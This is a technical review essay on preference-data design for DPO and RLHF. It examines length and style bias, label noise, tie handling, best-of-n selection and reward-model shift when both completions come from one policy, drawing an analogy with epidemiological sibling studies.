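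*RECOM* (2026) provides a little more evidence about length. Five models answered questions from 11,528 Reddit posts, all instructed to stay under 50 words. Their average lengths ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words. These averages don't determine ρ_s, but they constrain it. Given those extremes, the variance between the five averages is at least 44 (in squared words). For ρ_s to be as low as 0.2, the lengths of one model's answers to the same post would need a standard deviation of at least 13 words, which is more than the tersest model's average length. A share that low seems unlikely for these models.

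The share for quality presumably depends on the pool of models. It should be large in a dataset like UltraFeedback, which mixes 17 models of very different ability, and smaller in a pool of leading models. A developer could estimate both shares with little effort by sampling several completions per prompt from each model and scoring them all with one reward model. However, the reward model's bias toward longer completions would affect the estimate for quality.

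### Two ways for style to gain weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) divide the features of a completion into core features, which determine its true quality, and spurious features, such as length, which should not affect what the model learns. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a completion is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Under this assumption, DPO becomes a logistic regression on the feature differences between the winning and losing completions.

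As long as the predicted differences in score are small, the solution follows from a set of linear equations. With one core feature and one style feature, the weight that DPO adds to style is proportional to

vμ_s − cμ_c

Here μ_s is the winner's style feature minus the loser's, averaged over pairs, and μ_c is the same average for the core feature. The average squared difference in the core feature is v, and the average product of the core and style differences is c, which is positive if better answers tend to be longer.

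*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways style differences can predict the winner. They can predict it directly, which the paper calls "mean spurious bias" (the contribution of μ_s), or they can gain predictive power by correlating with core differences, which it calls "correlation leakage" (the contribution of c).

The minus sign makes leakage less intuitive than its name suggests. Suppose v = 1, c = 0.5 and μ_c = 0.4. If winners and losers are the same length, the result is −0.2, and DPO teaches the model to avoid length. Longer answers are usually better in these data, so if they don't win more often, something about length must count against them. If winners are longer by 0.3, the result is 0.1, and the model learns to favor length. If they are longer by 0.2, the two contributions cancel, because that is the extra length their better quality would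 imply.

Sampling both answers in a pair from the same policy mainly affects the mean length gap. When the answers come from different policies, part of that gap can arise because the policy that wins more often also writes longer answers. Using one policy removes that part, but not the part that comes from how the judge chooses.

Style and quality also remain correlated, because a single policy's more thorough answers still tend to be longer. With same-policy sampling, the correlation that matters is the one within that policy, which may be weaker or stronger than the one across the pool.

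### Would more data remove the weight on style?

In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about their work, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) say their theorems and experiments suggest that DPO makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. They add that this happens even with infinite data and no misspecified preference data.

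Taken literally, this conflicts with the fact that a correctly specified Bradley-Terry model recovers the true weights from unlimited data. If the true score depends only on core features, the model should give style zero weight, however strongly style correlates with quality, as long as style is not an exact function of the core features.

The theorem avoids this conflict by claiming only that a mean gap or a correlation "generically" leads to a nonzero weight on style, meaning for all but a vanishingly small set of possible values of μ_s, μ_c, v and c. This assumes the four values can vary freely, but labels that depend only on core features tie them together. If the feature differences are normally distributed, for example, μ_s equals cμ_c/v, and the two contributions cancel exactly. The theorem thus treats the case in which annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and ignore style as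 a rare exception. This follows from the equations, but Moya and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

The simulations don't settle whether the remaining style differences count for more. In one, the labels depended only on core features, and style was correlated with those features. Over 15,000 steps of training on 10,000 pairs, the weight on style rose too far and then drifted down, ending above the value the equations predicted. A sample of 10,000 pairs leaves some weight on style by chance, and because the weight was still falling, it's hard to tell where it would have settled.

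Another simulation is harder to dismiss. The labels again came from core features, and Moya and colleagues reversed the direction of the style features in the test data. Accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with up to 50,000 training pairs. They had limited the total size of the model's weights. If such a limit is tight, the model can no longer represent the true score and may fit the training data better by putting some weight on style. But it isn't obvious that the limit alone could cause such a large drop.

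The weight on style persists only if style helps predict the label in a way that the core features available to the model do not. Moya and colleagues' more realistic tests meet this condition. In a test with neural networks, the core features were noisy readings of quality, while a shortcut feature tracked quality almost exactly. In a test with a language model, they invented pairs of hotels and computed features such as lobby size and building age directly from each hotel's true value. After ordinary DPO, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of pairs like those in training. Accuracy fell to 74% when these features were unrelated to value and to 64% when the relationship was reversed.

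Real preference data probably meet the condition too. Annotators may like long answers for their own sake, and a reward model can measure length more accurately than it can check facts. Limited training also matters because, as Moya and colleagues show, the first step of DPO changes each weight in proportion to the mean gap between winners and losers. A style cue can therefore gain weight immediately, even if longer training would remove it. Same-policy pairs remove the part of this gap that comes from the source, but they don't make the reward model better at judging quality or change what annotators like.

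### Length within one policy

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest early evidence that length matters within one policy, in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score 4,000 outputs of a single fine-tuned model, and found that longer outputs tended to score higher. Much of HH-RLHF consists of same-policy pairs, so labels on such pairs evidently do not prevent a reward model from favouring length.

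Shen and colleagues treated this as a bias. They trained a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the preference for length, and discarded it before reinforcement learning. A later paper, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025), treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of one problem and proposes a single training method for all of them. The style feature in Moya and colleagues' theory could also be any of these.

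A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because longer answers may be better. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Scores on the benchmark's rubric rose with length for both models.

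The researchers note that a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric. The extra points may partly reflect useful clinical reasoning and partly reward length alone. Either way, length can predict the score when one model writes all the answers. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary same-policy pairs, because instructions produced the length differences here, and two samples from the same prompt would usually differ much less.

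Small differences can add up when developers repeat on-policy training. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, training Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers for two rounds made its answers 29% longer. The sibling comparison suggests that such growth could be hard to notice, because the policy's average length cancels within every pair. The new pairs after each round therefore don't show that the average has risen, but a comparison with answers from a fixed outside model would.

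Whether answers stop getting longer depends on the judge. If annotators have an ideal length in mind, they will start to prefer the shorter of two answers once the policy's average length exceeds it. A fixed reward model that rewards every additional word would keep favoring longer answers.

### Larger reward models rely less on length

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how reliance on style changes with scale. In *WorldPM*, they trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using users' votes as labels. Different people usually write the two answers to a question, so these pairs resemble cross-policy pairs more than same-policy ones.

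Wang, Lin and colleagues split the validation pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, a model classified 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. The early pattern fits Moya and colleagues' result that a style cue gains weight from the first training step. The later improvement is not part of their theory, which holds that more data from the same distribution does not remove that weight.

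The models' choices were also more strongly correlated with length than the human votes were. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on style, but the comparison alone doesn't show this, because the same difference can appear when a model makes the best possible use of its information. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time and a model has no other information, its best strategy is to choose the longer answer every time. Its choices then correlate perfectly with length, while the votes have a correlation of only 0.2.

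The trend with scale is more informative. The correlation between the models' choices and length tended to fall as the models and the training data grew. This trend also appeared when the reward models chose among answers from a single policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled 256 of its answers per prompt and had reward models from different stages of training pick the best. The chosen answers became shorter on average as training progressed, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

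These reward models learned to depend less on length without any same-policy training pairs, probably because larger, better-trained models estimate quality more accurately. In the formula for a reward model that has access to length, halving the error variance E halves the relative weight on length. Improving the reward model may therefore reduce this weight more than changing where the pairs come from.

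Scale does not remove a preference that annotators really have. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested how well their models predicted three sets of labels, with and without a separate adjustment for length and formatting. The adjustment made a considerable difference for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, but little for HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled using guidelines. So how much style counts also depends on who does the labelling.

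### Is the effect amplified?

It is fairly clear that style differences persist within one policy and can influence training. The sibling literature raises the stronger possibility that the same difference in length counts for more because both completions come from the same source. To show this, researchers would have to compare same-policy and cross-policy pairs labelled by the same judge.

Sun and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They used one preference model to label both UltraFeedback's cross-policy pairs and pairs of Llama's own answers. Llama's answers became shorter after training on the cross-policy pairs but longer after training on its own, which is the direction we would expect from amplification. But UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, and training on them may have moved Llama's answers towards their typical length even if a given difference in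 length counted equally in both kinds of pairs.

A direct test, which no known study has run, would train one reward model on same-policy pairs and another on cross-policy pairs, using the same prompts and judge for both. Researchers could then pad a set of answers with words that add nothing and measure how much each model's scores rise. If amplification occurs, the scores should rise more for the model trained on same-policy pairs, especially when the cross-policy pool contains models that differ more in quality than in style.

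## Are labels noisier when both completions come from one policy?

Two samples from one model are often about equally good, so an annotator has little basis for choosing between them and will fairly often pick the worse one. Fixing the policy may therefore remove style differences but leave labels that are close to random.

### How often the annotator picks the better answer

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out an example with two answers sampled from one model. They assume that the quality of the model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and that the annotator picks the better answer with probability

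σ(β|r_1 − r_2|)

Here r_1 and r_2 are the true qualities of the two answers, and β is the annotator's skill (not the β in DPO). An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β is almost always right. The share of correct labels then depends only on how much the reward gap varies, measured in units that include the annotator's skill. As the variance of this scaled gap goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 10, the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3%. (Sun, Shen and Ton attach these percentages to the variance of a single answer's quality. Recalculating them shows that they match the variance of the gap, which is twice as large.)

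The same calculation gives the drop in label accuracy when both completions come from one policy. Suppose that differences between policies account for half the variance in quality among a large pool of policies' answers to a prompt. The reward gap in a same-policy pair then has half the variance of the gap in a cross-policy pair. If annotators label 77.8% of the cross-policy pairs correctly, they will label 72.5% of the same-policy pairs correctly.

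The assumption that accuracy rises with the gap comes from psychological research on how people judge magnitudes, and the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of it. The assumption seems safe, since the reward models Meta built for Llama 2 in 2023 agreed with human labels least often on pairs that annotators had marked as nearly equal. Near-ties are also common in cross-policy data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examined 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 models, and 31% of the votes were ties.

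### How many more labels does it take?

Statisticians measure how much a dataset reveals about a model's weights by its Fisher information. The larger it is, the more precise the estimates. For a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of features, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it as

I = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(φ_i1 − φ_i2)(φ_i1 − φ_i2)ᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled pairs. The vectors φ_i1 and φ_i2 hold the features of the two completions in pair i, and p_i is the probability that the first one wins. The feature difference times its own transpose grows as the completions become more different. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of the label, and it reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the two completions are equally likely to win.

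With quality as the only feature and d as the difference in quality, each pair contributes p(1 − p)d² of information. When the differences are small, p(1 − p) stays close to 1/4, so the average contribution is about a quarter of the variance of d. If half the variance in quality lies between policies, same-policy pairs provide half as much information per label, so a developer needs twice as many labels for the same precision.

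Labels on pairs with very wide reward gaps also provide little information, because p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero. Shen, Sun and Ton compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. In the one-feature model, a label is most informative when the reward gap is about 2.4 points, at which the better completion wins 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 5 points is slightly less informative than one with a gap of 1.

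How much label noise using one policy adds therefore depends on how wide the quality gaps were in cross-policy pairs. The table assumes that gaps are normally distributed and that half the variance in quality is between policies.

| Variance of the cross-policy gap | Correct labels, cross-policy | Correct labels, same-policy | Same-policy labels needed per cross-policy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Just over 50% | Just over 50% | 2.0 |
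| 2 | 73% | 68% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 78% | 73% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 83% | 78% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 87% | 83% | 0.9 |

In the last row, the same-policy labels are wrong more often but still more informative, because many of the cross-policy pairs have an obvious winner. A developer with a pool of very unequal models may therefore lose nothing by switching to one policy. When the models have similar ability, quality gaps are small in both kinds of pair, but less of the variance in quality probably lies between policies, so the factor would be below 2 there too.

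Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight ways of choosing which pairs to send to an annotator, using three language models, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and simulated labels. The best and most stable methods chose the set of pairs that maximised the determinant of the Fisher information. They did better than choosing the pairs whose outcomes the reward model predicted with the least certainty, or those with the widest predicted gaps. This fits the idea that moderate gaps are best, although maximising the determinant also favours variety in the features.

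### A near-even vote can hide a large difference

A coin-toss label can mean that the two completions are about equally good or, as Xing points out, that the annotator missed the difference. For example, a hurried reader may not notice that a fluent answer is subtly misleading. In Xing's model, the log-odds that the better answer wins equal the reward gap times the annotator's attention to that pair. A gap of 2 points with a tenth of full attention therefore gives the same odds as a gap of 0.2 with full attention.

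No number of votes can distinguish these cases, because only the product affects the vote. The product also determines how many votes it takes to identify the better answer. For an error rate of at most 5%, Xing's formula gives a minimum of about 81 votes when the product is 0.2 and about 324 when it is 0.1, so halving the attention quadruples the minimum.

Two samples from one policy usually have a similar tone and layout. An annotator who can't choose by appearance may read more closely, in which case same-policy pairs would have better labels than their small gaps suggest, or she may give up and guess. The calculations above hold the annotator's skill fixed, so which happens more often remains an empirical question.

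Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in the Chatbot Arena votes. If attention varies between pairs, votes can form circular patterns, with model A favoured over B, B over C, and C over A by margins that no single set of scores can reproduce. These patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. Xing notes that pooling votes from different prompts and voters can also create them.

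### Wrong labels and mismeasured quality

Random errors in preference labels mostly make an estimate less precise, because a label corresponds to the outcome in a sibling study. The measurement errors that shrink sibling estimates are in the exposure. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for the worse answer sometimes winning, so with enough labels it still recovers the right weights.

Annotators who click at random on some pairs violate the model's assumptions. But if they do so on a tenth of pairs and the gaps are small, every weight shrinks by about a tenth, so the relative weights of quality and style stay the same.

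When a developer uses a reward model's scores to measure quality, the model's errors act like errors in the exposure. Developers use scores this way when they pick the best-scoring and worst-scoring of several samples, as Wang and colleagues did in their safety experiments, or discard pairs whose scores are too close. The attenuation formula from sibling studies then applies to the scores. Suppose that the scores have a reliability of 0.8 among all completions of a prompt, and that the scores of two completions from one policy correlate at 0.5. A 2-point difference in scores then corresponds to an average difference in true quality of 1.6 points if the completions come from different policies, but only 1.2 points if they come from the same policy.

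This reward model also makes mistakes more often on same-policy pairs. If quality and errors are normally distributed, it would pick the better completion in 85% of random cross-policy pairs and 78% of random same-policy pairs. If the model only labels pairs that the developer chose without looking at the scores, and its errors are unrelated to the text, they act much like a noisy annotator's errors. If its errors depend on length, they act like a preference for length.

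### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton suggest widening the gaps by comparing answers to different prompts. An annotator might see an answer to a cooking question next to an answer to a maths question and decide which one answers its question better.

They prove that comparing answers to different prompts produces, on average, at least as many correct labels as comparing answers to the same prompt, under two conditions. The distribution of answer quality must be symmetric and single-peaked, with the same shape for every prompt, though its centre and width can vary. The annotator's accuracy must also rise with the quality gap at a diminishing rate. The proof uses the fact that prompts differ in how good their answers are on average, which can only widen the typical gap between answers to different prompts. Prompts also differ in how much their answers vary in quality.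 Pairing an answer from a prompt with more varied answers and one from a prompt with less varied answers gives a correct label at least as often as the average of two same-prompt pairs, one from each prompt. Suppose the scaled gap between two answers to the same prompt has a variance of 1, so that 67.5% of labels are correct. If the prompts' averages vary as much as the answers to a single prompt do, the variance doubles for pairs from different prompts, and 72.5% of their labels are correct.

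Sun, Shen and Ton used about 42,000 harmlessness prompts and 43,000 helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's data. Six language models each generated ten answers per prompt. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with random errors that became rarer as the gap between the two answers' scores grew. The researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs and used each one to select the best of 500 answers to each of roughly 2,300 test prompts per dataset. The existing reward model then scored the selected answers. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected higher-scoring answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

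To find out why, they ranked the ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. In one they paired the two middle-ranked answers, and in the other they paired the best with the worst. With middle-ranked answers, training on same-prompt pairs often produced a reward model that did not help choose answers, and comparing across prompts improved it substantially. With the best and worst answers, comparing across prompts mattered much less.

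Random pairs had about the same average gap as the middle-ranked pairs, so two ordinary samples from one of these models were close enough in quality for weak labels to be a practical problem. *Reviving The Classics*, by the same three researchers, also reports that cross-prompt comparisons usually made labelling more efficient, whichever of the eight methods was used to choose the pairs.

Pairing completions from different prompts brings back every confounder that a shared prompt had cancelled. In the example above, half the variance in the gap comes from the prompts, so many labels reflect which question was easier to answer well. If annotators are generous to answers about code, and such answers have more headings, headings will predict the winner even if they never help within a prompt. In epidemiological terms, this gives up comparison within families to get a larger difference in exposure.

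The experiments could not fully show this drawback. One reward model scored every answer on a single scale, and its scores were used both to label the training pairs and to grade the final choices. People may have no common scale for recipes and proofs. DPO in its usual form also can't use pairs whose completions answer different prompts, because the term Z(x) in its derivation cancels only when the prompt is the same.

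### Does training need wide gaps?

A small quality gap between two answers can harm training by making labels unreliable or by leaving little to learn even when the label is right. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, come close to isolating the second effect. They used a reward model to score several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and always made the higher-scoring answer the winner, however small the gap. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions.

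| Change in the training pairs | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Same winners, gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Same winners, gap widened from 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Better winners, wide gap of about 3.5 | 24.3 | 33.0 |
| Better winners, narrow gap of about 1.4 | 21.3 | 28.4 |

Widening the gap between winner and loser added about one point when the winners stayed the same, while better winners added seven to nine. Narrow gaps evidently do little harm if the label is right, at least as judged by the reward model that assigned it. For same-policy pairs, the main concern is therefore the quality of the winner, which can be no better than the best answer the policy produces.

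Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a more extreme example of learning from a small gap. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they trained it with DPO on pairs in which the winner had three headings and the loser had two, the average rose to 81.1. It fell to 1.1 when the two-heading answer won, and barely changed when both answers had three. A style difference as small as one heading can therefore change a model drastically if it separates winner from loser in the same direction in every pair.

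The hypothesis in the title is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. To test how large the difference must be, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and built a dataset from each of the 21 pairs, always labelling the larger model's answer as preferred. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The benefit of training Tulu 3 8B SFT on these datasets grew with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off.

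Training on pairs with winners from the 3-billion-parameter model and losers from the 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 data, which required much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's completion in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9. Changing about one label in five therefore barely changed the average, perhaps because the two completions in many of those pairs were similar in quality.

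*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. It reports that further training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but that pairing the same texts with much poorer ones gave a useful signal. The developers deliberately made the losers as bad as possible, whereas Pan and colleagues gained little from worse losers. A plateau like the one Geng and colleagues found could explain both results if Pan and colleagues' original pairs already had wide enough gaps in quality.

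All these two-model recipes also introduce a style cue, and Curci and colleagues saw much smaller gains from them than from judged data (an average of 0.55 points against 3.18 for Qwen2 1.5B Instruct). A large difference between the models also doesn't guarantee a correct label on each pair. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares labels based on model size with known correct answers. In the minority of pairs where those answers could settle which response was better, the labels were right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

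Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested wrong labels on same-policy pairs in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions written by the smaller Nemotron-4B, one pair for each of 3,500 maths problems, and varied whether the winner and the loser had reached the correct answer. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on maths before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Pairs with a correct winner and an incorrect loser worked best, but even pairs with an incorrect winner and a correct loser gave some improvement.

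Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That may be right, but if reversing the labels doesn't reverse the effect, part of the gain may not depend on the labels. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about how much label noise a model can tolerate.

They also had a judge model rate the reasoning in pairs from a 32-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rated gaps worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. Wide gaps did help here, mainly by reducing the amount of data needed.

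### Are difficult pairs just badly labelled?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on some pairs makes models worse. They trained models on half of a dataset, measured the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, and called the pairs with a high loss difficult. Across four models trained on UltraFeedback data, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

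To check whether these pairs were mislabelled, they flipped the labels on the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The test rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but it is less informative about labels that are close to random, because flipping them leaves them close to random.

Their evidence on model size is better. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. If the harder pairs had contained only noise, the larger model should not have benefited from them. However, a pair can be difficult in this sense even when its reward gap is large, because the model may be unable to detect the gap, as with the hidden differences that Xing describes.

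### When training lowers the probability of the better answer

Pairs of very similar completions can cause a separate problem in DPO, even when every label is correct. The DPO loss depends only on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's. Suppose training cuts the winner's probability to 37% of its original value and the loser's to 2%. With DPO's β parameter set to 0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.56, even though the better answer has become less likely.

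*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and traces it to pairs whose answers are too similar. A language model represents similar answers similarly, so an update that makes the loser less likely tends to make the winner less likely too. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which can mean the opposite of the winner. As a result, training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it more likely to comply.

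The paper scores each pair based on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the harm. More labels or more careful annotators would not have helped, because the labels did not cause the harm. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs doesn't have this problem, because only the differences between the scores it gives answers matter.

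Same-policy pairs should be more prone to displacement insofar as their completions are more alike, but displacement also occurs in other pairs. Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both answers fall when the winners came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the losers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Of their 21 datasets, only these two left the model worse than before training. They suspect the drop was so harmful because both answers were far better than the model's own, so training pushed it away from good behaviour. On-policy pairs avoid this problem because the model being trained wrote both answers, but the answers can still be too similar.

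## Which pairs drop out, and does each completion change how the other is judged?

A mother who smoked in every pregnancy, or in none, adds nothing to a sibling study of smoking. In the Swedish birthweight study by Juárez and Merlo, the sibling analysis covered less than a tenth as many children as the conventional one, because few mothers had smoked in one pregnancy and not in another. The sibling estimate describes only these mothers. They may differ from other mothers, and smoking may do their babies more harm, or less.

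Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, worked out what happens when the effect varies between families. Let U stand for everything a family shares, b(U) for the effect of the exposure in such a family, and v(U) for how much the exposure varies among its children. In a linear model, and if family size is unrelated to U, the estimate approaches

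E[v(U) b(U)] / E[v(U)]

where E is the average over families. Each family counts in proportion to its variation in exposure. In their example, U follows a normal distribution around zero and the effect equals U, so the average effect is zero. The variation in exposure rises with U from 0.2 to 1.2, and the estimate comes out at 0.4. Every pair of siblings in this example differs in exposure, so the problem can arise even if no family drops out.

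The same weighting applies to completions, at least when the gaps are small. Suppose an extra 100 words adds 0.3 points to a story and takes 0.3 points off a summary, and half the prompts ask for each. The average effect of length is then zero. But if a policy's stories vary twice as much in length as its summaries, they have four times the variance, and a reward model with a single weight for length would learn +0.18 points per 100 words. A reward model that can distinguish the two tasks would avoid this error. In same-policy data, how much each prompt counts depends on how much one model's completions vary, while in cross-policy data it also depends on the differences between models.

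### Dropping ties and filtering by margin

Many datasets let annotators declare a tie, and developers often discard the tied pairs. This need not bias the weights. Under Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model to ties, the remaining votes follow the ordinary model exactly.

But ties are most likely when one completion is better and the other has the more attractive style. Suppose one completion in each pair is better by a point, one is more attractive by a point, and annotators call any combined gap under half a point a tie. The gap is two points when the same completion has both advantages and zero otherwise, so if ties are dropped, style predicts every remaining label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed how badly reward models do when few training pairs require a tradeoff between two qualities, which is one reason to train on ties instead of dropping them. Dropping ties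 can cause this problem in any pairwise data, but same-policy pairs probably produce more ties because their quality gaps are smaller.

Filtering by score margin (keeping only pairs whose scores are far apart) has a similar effect on prompts. Suppose the scores for a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on stories and 0.5 on summaries. Requiring a gap of at least 1.5 points keeps 48% of random story pairs and 3% of summary pairs, so a dataset that was half stories becomes 93% stories.

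*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives theoretical support for such filters by showing that DPO converges faster on pairs with a large margin in both the reward and the policy's probabilities. Faster convergence helps only if the scores are right. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that a scoring model's bias towards length would carry over into the selected pairs, and corrects for it. Length does not fully explain why selection works. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), training on the longest tenth of a dataset's pairs worked better than training on a random tenth, but clearly worse than training on a tenth chosen by reward gap.

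### The best and worst of many samples

Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring of many samples widens the quality gap, but it also selects for the reward model's mistakes.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in the scores reflects true quality, 20% reflects a preference for length, and 30% is random error, with the three unrelated. On average, any gap in score then divides in those proportions. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations of the score, assuming normal distributions.

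| Samples per prompt | Score gap | Part from quality | Part from length | Part from error | Winner is better | Winner is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 75% | 65% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 92% | 78% |
| 100 | 5.02 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.50 | over 99% | 96% |

With 100 samples, label noise has almost disappeared, but a model in training could also predict 96% of the labels correctly from length alone. The best completion's score also overstates its quality, since only half of its lead over the average is real. These problems are not limited to a single policy. In a pool of several models, the same selection would favour whichever models write in the style that the scorer rates highly.

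Real selection effects can be milder. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The chosen response was 7.5% longer than the rejected one on average, and it was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Length and score correlated at 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main influence on the scores, which seems right, but the table suggests that the same correlation would matter more with many more candidates.

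Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested larger numbers of samples in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on the best and worst of its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. With 5, 20, 60 and 400 samples per prompt, the length-adjusted win rates were 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0%, respectively. The unadjusted rate also fell, from 47.9% with 5 samples to 42.0% with 400, so the adjustment for length doesn't explain the decline.

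Most of the problem came from using the lowest-scoring answers as losers. When Xiao and colleagues kept the best of 400 answers as the winner but chose a loser about two standard deviations below the mean, the adjusted win rate rose to 49.1%. They suggest that training on extreme answers overfits to outliers, and note that the DPO loss on such pairs approaches zero, which leaves little to learn from. Scoring errors could also explain the result, because the lowest of 400 scores is the most likely to be a mistake or to belong to an odd text. They didn't measure style or scoring errors in the selected answers, so their results can't separate these explanations.

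The same problem can occur with a smaller pool. In several settings of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), DPO did better with two random completions out of six than with the best and worst.

### What happens when the policy changes?

Even without a filter, same-policy pairs include only the kinds of answer that one policy writes. Pan and colleagues prove that a step of DPO leaves the probability of a very good response unchanged if the data contain no such response. The theorem is idealised because a real language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so training on one answer shifts the probabilities of others, but nothing in the data directs those shifts towards the missing response.

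This limit matters most in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from the starting policy doesn't solve this if the reward model can't express the true reward. The best approximation for the starting policy's answers is then generally not the best for the new policy's. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, the reward model ranked the starting policy's actions well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then began to drop.

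Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs the new policy would be likely to produce. Each pair's weight is the probability of both completions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, their method had a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

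The reweighting probably doesn't account for most of the improvement. In the language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only about 1.4% more. Their method also lets the policy move further by penalising its distance from the previous stage instead of from the starting model. In a test with a single random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model.

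Collecting new pairs from each new policy is the more direct solution. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. In each round they sampled pairs from the latest policy for 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. The gap between the new reward model's scores and the larger model's shrank over the rounds but did not close. Training on the pairs from all rounds together worked best. Both completions in each pooled pair still come from the same policy, so a developer can apparently widen the range without giving up the shared source. But pooling also increases the number of pairs, which may account for some of the benefit.

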